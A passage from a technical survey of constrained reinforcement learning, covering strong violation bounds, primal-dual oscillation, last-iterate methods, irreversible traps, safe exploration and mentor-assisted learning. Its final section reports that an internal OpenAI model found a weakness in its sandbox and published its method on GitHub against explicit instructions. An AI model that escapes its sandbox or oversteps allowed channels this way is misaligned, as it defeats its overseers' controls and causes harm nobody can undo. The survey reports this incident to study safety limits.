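Exponential reweighting changes the log-odds $z_k=\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$ by $\eta(1-\lambda_k)$. The multiplier $\lambda_k$ rises as long as utility is below the threshold, so it peaks when utility reaches the threshold. By then it is well above its correct value of 1, so utility keeps rising past the threshold. The multiplier then falls, and the cycle repeats.

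With a step size of $\eta=0.01$, each small swing takes about 1,260 episodes. If $p_k$ swings smoothly between 0.3 and 0.7, the shortfalls add up to about 64,000 over a million episodes. The signed violation over the same episodes is at most 400 if $\lambda$ stays between 0 and 4. A smaller step size slows the swings but doesn't damp them.

Müller and colleagues saw this behavior in simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where the utility was nearly the opposite of the reward. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint, and changing its learning rate affected how often it oscillated but not how far. It still looked better than their method when measured by signed regret and violation.

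### Bounds on strong violation

Their method damps the oscillation by adding $\tau$ times the policy's entropy and $\tau\lambda^2/2$ to the Lagrangian. For the machine, the updates become

$$z_{k+1}=(1-\eta\tau)z_k+\eta(1-\lambda_k),\qquad\lambda_{k+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k+\eta(p_k-0.5).$$

The factor $1-\eta\tau$ damps the swings, but it also moves the resting point to $p-0.5=\tau\lambda\approx\tau$, so a shortfall of about $\tau$ remains. With $\eta=\tau=0.01$, small swings shrink tenfold in about 26,000 episodes, and the final shortfall is 0.01. A larger $\tau$ would damp the swings faster but leave a larger shortfall.

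Müller and colleagues balance these effects with $\tau=K^{-1/7}$ and prove that, with high probability, strong regret and strong violation are at most of order $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$. If the constant in this bound were 1, the bound on the average shortfall would fall to 0.01 only after $10^{28}$ episodes. In the experiments they tuned the parameters by hand, because a benefit would have taken many episodes to appear with the theoretical values.

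*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) improves both rates to $\sqrt K$, again with high probability. The dual variable in its algorithm does not depend on its past values. It is zero if the current policy meets the constraint under an optimistic estimate, and otherwise equals a fixed maximum that the agent computes from the Slater margin.

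In the machine, this maximum is 4. Suppose the agent knew the utilities and updated the log-odds with step size 0.01. The log-odds would rise by 0.01 while the constraint holds and fall by 0.03 once it fails. If $p_k$ started at 0.5, it would never exceed 0.5025. The policy would still move back and forth, but only within about one small step of the solution.

The constants are still large. For episodes of ten steps, 100 states and ten actions, the violation bound falls below the largest possible total violation only after about a billion episodes, ignoring logarithms and constant factors.

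Two other methods use additional safety measures. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) assumes that the agent already knows a strictly safe policy. The agent first follows this policy for some episodes to collect data, which lowers reward but causes no shortfall in utility.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the constraint by a margin that shrinks over time. The signed measure only requires the margins to cover the errors in total, but the strong measure requires the margin to cover the error in almost every episode, so the margin must shrink no faster than the errors do. A margin that shrinks this slowly limits the total shortfall in utility to nearly a constant but raises strong regret to order $K^{5/6}$.

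| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Guarantee for the last policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | No |
| Müller and colleagues | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | $K^{1/2}$ | $K^{1/2}$ | No |
| Zuo and colleagues | $K^{5/6}$ | Near-constant | Yes |

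All four results are for tabular problems with fixed-length episodes. Müller and colleagues list function approximation and the average-reward setting as open directions, and no published result appears to bound strong violation when the two are combined.

The definition itself is harder to transfer to an unbroken run. The natural candidate is $\sum_t\max\{0,b-J_g^{\pi_t}\}$, which adds up how far each policy's utility gain falls below $b$. Suppose a machine has two identical modes, where staying earns utility 1 and switching earns 0. One policy moves to mode 1 and stays there, another does the same with mode 2, and both have a utility gain of 1. But an agent that starts in mode 2 and alternates between these policies, starting with the one for mode 1, switches at every step and never earns any utility. Its strong violation by this definition is still zero. This cannot happen in an episodic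 problem, because the agent follows each policy for a whole episode and $V_g^{\pi_k}$ is the utility it can expect to collect.

A feasible policy can have long stretches without utility. In the original two-mode machine, the policy with reward gain 0.490 meets the constraint exactly but stays in mode 2 for about 98 steps at a time. Neither measure counts such stretches as violations if later utility offsets them.

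### Zero violation by tightening the threshold

An agent can eliminate signed violation by learning with a slightly higher threshold, $b+\varepsilon$. If its algorithm keeps the violation of this stricter constraint below $C\sqrt T$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(b-g(s_t,a_t)\big)\le C\sqrt T-\varepsilon T,$$

and the right side is zero for $\varepsilon=C/\sqrt T$.

Mixing two occupation measures shows how much reward this costs. Let $q^*$ belong to the optimal policy and $\bar q$ to the Slater policy $\bar\pi$, whose utility gain is at least $b+\delta$. For $\varepsilon\le\delta$, define

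$$q_\varepsilon=\Big(1-\frac\varepsilon\delta\Big)q^*+\frac\varepsilon\delta\,\bar q .$$

Since gains are linear in the occupation measure, the utility gain of $q_\varepsilon$ is at least

$$\Big(1-\frac\varepsilon\delta\Big)b+\frac\varepsilon\delta(b+\delta)=b+\varepsilon,$$

so it satisfies the stricter constraint. Its reward gain is lower than $J_r^*$ by

$$\frac\varepsilon\delta\big(J_r^*-J_r^{\bar\pi}\big)\le\frac\varepsilon\delta .$$

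The best policy for the stricter constraint loses no more than this mixture. Over the whole run, the extra loss is at most $\varepsilon T/\delta=C\sqrt T/\delta$, so regret of order $\sqrt T$ remains of order $\sqrt T$.

For the cool/hot machine with a margin of 0.1, this bound allows a loss of 0.1 per step when the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.71, far more than the actual loss of 0.0033 found earlier.

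The argument works only for long runs. The tightening $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed $\delta$, because then there may be no policy that satisfies the stricter constraint. The stricter problem also has a margin of only $\delta-\varepsilon$, which raises the limit on the dual variable. If $\varepsilon\le\delta/2$, this limit at most doubles, but that requires $T\ge4C^2/\delta^2$. For $C=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is 400 million steps. The agent also has to know $C$, which usually depends on the mixing time or the span.

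The stricter problem also needs an optimal policy that can serve as a benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues claim zero violation for algorithms that otherwise require constant gains only for the optimal policy, but to do so they assume constant gains for every stationary policy.

The two-mode machine shows why the original assumption is not enough. With $b=0$, the optimal policy moves to mode 2 and stays there, so its gains are the same from both modes. Any positive $\varepsilon$ forces the machine to keep returning to mode 1, and then no stationary policy is optimal, as in the earlier example with $b=0.5$. The stronger assumption excludes this machine because one of its policies is to always stay.

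Triple-QA, a tabular model-free algorithm by Honghao Wei, Xin Liu and Lei Ying (2022), relies on this stronger assumption and achieves zero violation with regret of order $T^{5/6}$ in sufficiently long runs. It keeps one table of action values for reward, another for utility, and a "virtual queue" that grows when utility falls short and serves as the dual variable.

UC-CURL, by Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2022), achieves zero violation with regret of order $\sqrt T$ in ergodic tabular problems. In their monograph, Aggarwal and colleagues describe a version that estimates the transition probabilities and plans optimistically. It tightens the constraint by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\ln t/t}$ and updates the plan whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. The tightening therefore shrinks as the agent learns, and the agent does not need to know $T$ in advance.

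The required Slater margin $\delta$ also shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows. It must exceed $S\,T_M\sqrt{A\ln T/T}$ plus a smaller term, where $T_M$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy. With $S=10$ states, $A=2$ actions and $T_M=10$, the first term falls below a margin of $\delta=0.1$ after about 35 million steps.

These guarantees bound only the signed sum. With $b=0.5$, an agent that earns no utility for 490,000 steps and full utility for the next 510,000 counts as having zero violation.

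### Expected violation and averaged policies

A bound in expectation also lets surpluses in some runs offset violations in others. If a run is equally likely to end with a violation of 500,000 or a surplus of 500,000, the expected violation is zero. A high-probability bound rules out this offsetting between runs.

Many results also average over policies. For example, *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* bounds the expected violation averaged over all the policies the algorithm produces. The usual way to apply such a result is to use a mixture policy, which may draw a policy that violates the constraint. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing all the policies also takes a lot of memory. In practice, people therefore deploy the last policy,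 which these bounds do not cover. If the fast/gentle machine stops learning at the wrong point of a swing, it runs too fast indefinitely.

In a problem small enough to compute the occupation measures, one could average them instead and derive a single policy from the result.

### Making the last policy converge

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two methods for discounted problems. One of them, RPG-PD, uses the regularized updates described above, which Müller and colleagues later adapted to episodic learning. With exact policy values, every policy it produces after about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ updates has reward within $\varepsilon$ of optimal and violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$.

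This also limits the sum of the shortfalls. Over $K$ updates with $\varepsilon=K^{-1/7}$, the early policies contribute a total of order $K^{6/7}$, and the later ones add at most $\varepsilon K=K^{6/7}$. Tightening the constraint then makes the last policy feasible, which is stronger than zero violation on average.

RPG-PD also works with log-linear policies, which are softmax policies over known features. But its guarantee requires very accurate value estimates. To bound the error in value, the analysis divides the square root of the mean squared regression error by $\tau$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2$, and then takes the square root of the result. To reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, the mean squared error must therefore be of order $\varepsilon^8$, or about $10^{-8}$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

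The second method, OPG-PD, damps the oscillation without regularization. It predicts the next policy and Lagrange multiplier by repeating the last gradient step, then takes the actual step using the gradient at the predicted point. This lets it correct a swing before it grows too large. In the single-state machine with step size 0.1, small swings shrink tenfold in about 900 updates, whereas ordinary gradient steps slowly enlarge them.

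The error of OPG-PD provably falls exponentially if all optimal policies visit states with the same frequencies and every state can be the starting state, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. For ten equally likely starting states, two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem's worst-case constants guarantee a tenfold reduction in error only after roughly $10^{32}$ updates, with an unspecified constant set to 1. In a small simulation, Ding and colleagues found that OPG-PD hardly oscillated, while NPG-PD ended with a policy that violated the constraint.

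Lu and colleagues instead add a quadratic penalty for violation, which stops the machine from jumping between its fast and gentle settings at $\lambda=1$. With a penalty weight of 10, the best policy changes smoothly with $\lambda$, as $p=0.5+(1-\lambda)/10$. Starting from $\lambda=0$, each dual update halves the distance between $\lambda$ and 1, so the utility shortfall falls from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025 without oscillating.

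Each dual update requires solving a new policy optimization problem. For tabular and log-linear policies, Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ after order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations. The theorem does not cover neural network policies, but in their tests on simulated control tasks, the method performed about as well with these policies as established methods did. Like the results of Ding and colleagues, the theorem applies only to discounted problems.

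## Irreversible mistakes and agents that run continually

An agent that runs continually learns while it is in use, so its experiments have real consequences. After an error, the agent must continue from the resulting state, with no reset to the initial state. An episodic model leaves this out, which can change the optimal policy.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route earns 80, so the direct route would be better if each trip were an episode with a new robot. But a single robot on the direct route completes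 only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. On the safe route, it passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

Resets also take human labor, and some robot training looks episodic only because people keep undoing the robot's mistakes. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) mentions a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot continue until someone helps.

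The average-reward setting describes agents that run continually better than the episodic setting does. However, most of its theorems assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and this assumption provides much of the same protection as resets between episodes.

### The trap argument

Suppose two machines look alike, but one is good and the other is bad. Each has a button that the agent has never pressed, and waiting earns a reward of 0.5 per step. On the good machine, pressing the button leads to a state where the agent earns 1 per step from then on. On the bad machine, it leads to a state where the agent earns nothing and cannot leave. The best policy earns 1 per step on the good machine and 0.5 on the bad one.

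Both machines produce the same data until the agent presses the button, so its decision when to press cannot depend on which machine it has. Let $N$ be the number of steps it waits, with $N=T$ if it never presses. $N$ may be random, but it has the same distribution on both machines. The expected regrets are

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{good}}]=0.5\,\mathbb E[N],\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{bad}}]=0.5\,\big(T-\mathbb E[N]\big).$$

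Every learner's expected regrets on the two machines sum to $T/2$, so at least one is $T/4$ or more, which is at least 250,000 over a million steps. More computing power or better features would not help, because the data contain no information about the button.

A constraint allows the loss to take the form of violation. Let waiting earn reward 0.5 and utility 0.6, with $b=0.5$. Pressing the button now raises the reward to 1 on both machines, but utility falls to 0.5 on the good machine and to 0 on the bad one. The expected regret on the good machine is still $0.5\,\mathbb E[N]$. The expected violation on the bad machine is

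$$0.5\,\big(T-\mathbb E[N]\big)-0.1\,\mathbb E[N]=0.5\,T-0.6\,\mathbb E[N].$$

These two quantities cannot both be below $0.227\,T$, even if the agent knows that waiting is a Slater policy with a margin of 0.1. The agent can avoid all violation by waiting forever, but then it loses half of the available reward on the good machine.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar problem "Heaven or Hell". In this version, the agent must immediately choose between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

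### What the assumptions exclude

*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) concludes that regret guarantees are impossible for general decision processes, because the agent may be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. The paper therefore restricts its analysis to weakly communicating processes, where the optimal gain does not depend on the starting state.

In the version without a constraint, the optimal gain on the bad machine is 0.5 before the agent presses the button and 0 afterward, while on the good machine it is 1 in both states. Requiring the optimal gain to be the same in every state thus excludes the bad machine and keeps the good one, so an agent that can rely on this assumption can press the button without risk. More generally, a constant optimal gain means that the agent can still earn the same long-run average reward from any state an untried action leads to.

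In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They call a process ergodic if any state can be reached from any other under some policy. Most regret bounds use a stricter definition, which requires every policy to keep returning to every state, so the agent would recover from a mistake without trying to. Moldovan and Abbeel object that papers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much.

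The assumption that the agent can eventually recover from any mistake does not limit how long recovery takes. If the agent can leave the bad state with a probability of one in a billion per step, the assumption holds. But the chance of escape within a million steps is only 0.1 percent, so the trap argument applies almost unchanged. This affects the theorems' bounds only through their constants. The diameter is about a billion, so a regret bound that grows with it exceeds $T$ when $T$ is a million.

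### Checking the assumptions from one trajectory

An agent can estimate some of the constants in its regret bound while it runs. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, give the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from one trajectory without knowing any parameters of the chain. It uses the bounds

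$$(t_{\mathrm{relax}}-1)\ln2\;\le\;t_{\mathrm{mix}}\;\le\;t_{\mathrm{relax}}\ln\frac{4}{\mu_{\min}},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run probability of the least visited state. The relaxation time $t_{\mathrm{relax}}$ is the reciprocal of the spectral gap, which is 1 minus the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. For the cool/hot chain, this eigenvalue is 0.5, so $t_{\mathrm{relax}}=2$. With $\mu_{\min}=0.2$, the bounds are 0.7 and 6, and the true mixing time is 2.

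The procedure applies to finite ergodic chains that are reversible, meaning that in the long run the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ as often as from $s'$ to $s$. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) drops reversibility but still assumes ergodicity. Both methods therefore assume that the chain mixes and estimate only how fast. They also analyze a single chain, which corresponds to one fixed policy, but the regret bounds require a constant that holds for every policy. To learn how other policies behave, the agent would have to try their actions, including any that lead into a trap.

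Even for a single ergodic chain, rarely visited states limit how accurately an estimator can recover the spectral gap. Hsu and colleagues consider two-state chains where one state's long-run probability may be as low as one in a million. Any estimator that uses at most 250,000 steps will, on at least one of these chains, misestimate the spectral gap by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. With $S$ states, an accurate estimate can require on the order of $t_{\mathrm{relax}}\,S\log S$ steps, even if the chain visits all states about equally often. For the job scheduler, that is more than $10^{20}$ steps.

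An agent's data do not show a trap that the agent has not yet entered. If each step of a familiar routine carries a three-in-a-million probability of falling into a trap, the agent still has a 5 percent chance of completing a million steps safely. A clean record of a million steps therefore cannot rule out this hazard with more than 95 percent confidence, yet the same hazard gives a 95 percent chance of falling into the trap during the next million steps. For an action that the agent has never taken, the record gives no upper bound on the hazard.

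The span is also hard to estimate, even when there are no traps. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to compute a tight upper bound on the optimal span, even with a simulator and only three states and two actions. In the proof's example, the span is 1/2 when one reward is below 1/2, but if that reward is slightly above 1/2, a different policy becomes optimal and the span can be arbitrarily large. An algorithm would have to measure the reward with unlimited precision to tell the two cases apart.

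An agent that does not know the span must therefore allow for a large one. According to *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026), this caution adds initial regret of order $\mathrm{sp}(v^*)^2SA$ for any algorithm that does not know the span in advance. With a span of 20, 100 states ($S$) and ten actions ($A$), that is about 400,000, ignoring constants. REGAL's $S^{3/2}$ regret bound for an unknown span is in doubt because *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) reports a major flaw in its proof.

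### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies from which it can probably return to a home state. The agent has a prior belief about the transition probabilities. At a random recall time, it must be able to switch to a policy that reaches home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.95. A novice helicopter pilot similarly stays low enough to land safely at any moment.

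An agent needs to know the route back from a state, not only that one exists. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent is certain that it can return from a state, but the route is equally likely to start by going up or left. They count entering this state as unsafe because a single return policy has to work across all the models that the agent considers possible. Avoiding a list of unsafe states is also not enough, since the risk can depend on how often the agent visits a state.

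Deciding whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a lower bound on the chance of return. They replace the uncertain transition probabilities with their average $\bar P$ and add a penalty for uncertainty,

$$u(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E\big[\min\{0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\}\big].$$

If the agent believes that an action either always leads home or always leads into a ditch, with equal probability, then $\bar P$ is 0.5 for each outcome. The penalty is $-0.25-0.25=-0.5$, so the lower bound on the chance of return is $0.5-0.5=0$, although the actual chance is 0.5. Because the bound can be lower than the actual chance, the method is safe under the agent's belief but may forbid useful exploration. After finding the best return policy, the agent solves a discounted CMDP with a reward for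 exploration and a utility that measures the estimated chance of return.

The belief has to connect different states, so that the agent can learn about a dangerous place before going there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does this with a statistical model that predicts unvisited terrain from nearby measurements. In a test on a 120-by-70-meter area, a rover explored the safe ground around a crater without trying to enter it. A version that did not check for a way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

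The trap argument also applies to these methods. Pressing the button is irreversible on both machines, so an agent that must be able to return will never press it. It avoids the bad outcome but has a regret of $T/2$ on the good machine. Its safety also depends on a prior belief that it cannot fully check from a single trajectory.

### Asking for help

A mentor who knows the machine can answer the question about the button in one step. Plaut and colleagues use a mentor to obtain sublinear regret in multichain problems with infinitely many states. Their agent can ask at any step what the mentor would do. Regret compares the agent's expected reward with that of the mentor, who starts in the same state but follows a separate trajectory. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore keeps accumulating regret.

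The agent predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. It follows the prediction if the mentor has given the same answer in a state within distance $\varepsilon$, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random steps to improve its predictions. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's answer from a nearby state, instead of the answer for the current state, changes the distribution of the next state by at most a constant times the distance between the two states.

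One irreversible mistake can cost up to $T$, so the total risk of such mistakes has to shrink as the run gets longer. If states have $n$ coordinates, the agent makes on the order of $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ wrong predictions, up to logarithms, and chooses $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Each wrong prediction that it follows adds a risk of order $\varepsilon$, so the total risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying by $T$ gives

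$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\tilde O\big(T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}\big),$$

and the number of questions grows at the same rate.

Because the algorithm never uses the observed rewards and the theorem holds for any reward function between 0 and 1, the theorem also applies to the utility. If the mentor's expected total utility is at least $bT$, the agent's expected violation is also of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. This bound covers only the signed sum, and only in expectation.

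The rate worsens quickly as the number of coordinates grows. The job scheduler has ten queue lengths, so $n=10$ and the exponent is 21/22. Over a million steps, the agent would ask about 534,000 questions, ignoring constants. The average number of questions per step falls to 0.01 only after $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, a known class of policies that contains the mentor's policy, and a mentor who is always available.

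Without a mentor, the agent needs other protection against irreversible mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes earlier results on irreversible costs that combine three assumptions: a known strictly safe policy, periodic resets and observable safety costs.

Xie and colleagues' robots learn to detect and avoid states they cannot leave on their own, and ask a person to intervene if they enter one anyway. In continuous control tasks, this method required fewer samples and interventions than existing methods. But it works only if a person can undo the damage, for example by putting an object back on the table.

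### Systems that do recover

Defenders of the standard assumptions can reply that many engineered systems recover from mistakes. A queue drains once the server works faster than jobs arrive, and a network can clear congestion by rerouting traffic. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a controller regulates the water level in a tank, and under a suitable policy the level settles into a stable distribution around its target. Engineers can also build in recovery. If a technician replaces a broken machine after 1,000 steps, an agent that breaks it loses a lot of reward, but only temporarily, and the regret bounds can account for that loss.

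A model can also violate the assumptions for harmless reasons. Fruit and colleagues point out that designers often include states that the agent can never reach. In the video game Breakout, for example, a brick wall with a hole only in the middle is a valid picture, but the agent can't produce it from a full wall. Their algorithm, TUCRL, achieves $\sqrt T$ regret in finite unconstrained problems, including multichain ones, if the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The optimal gain therefore has to be constant only across the reachable states.

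TUCRL cannot determine which unseen states are unreachable. After $t$ steps, it ignores possible transitions to them from any state-action pair that it has tried more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times. With ten states and two actions, this limit is about 224 tries after a million steps. The limit rises over time, so TUCRL occasionally allows for these transitions again. Other optimistic algorithms can have linear regret because they keep trying to reach unreachable states that they assume have high rewards.

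The defenders' reply is convincing for queues and networks but not for every application in the literature. Ghosh and colleagues name routing and stock-market investment as natural infinite-horizon problems. Their paper and Satheesh and Aggarwal's also mention autonomous driving, where a crash is permanent. An investor may also never recover from large losses. Baumann and colleagues describe a game in which an investor stakes everything on each coin toss, gaining 50 percent on heads and losing 40 percent on tails. Starting from 100, the expected wealth after 100 tosses is about 13,000, but an investor who gets 50 heads and 50 tails has about 0.5 left.

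Whether a system counts as recovered also depends on what its state includes. If the scheduler delays an urgent hospital job, the queue may return to normal within minutes, after which the mistake has no further effect in the model. The harm to a patient may be permanent, but neither the queue lengths nor the average-utility constraint includes it.

### Long-running AI agents

Current AI agents can also take actions that nobody can fully undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the competition's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that blocked outside access, then submitted its method publicly. OpenAI quickly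 closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Nobody has shown that any regret or violation bound in this literature applies to such systems. The bounds require a fixed transition rule and usually also require that mistakes be recoverable, and nobody has established either condition for an agent that acts on the open internet.
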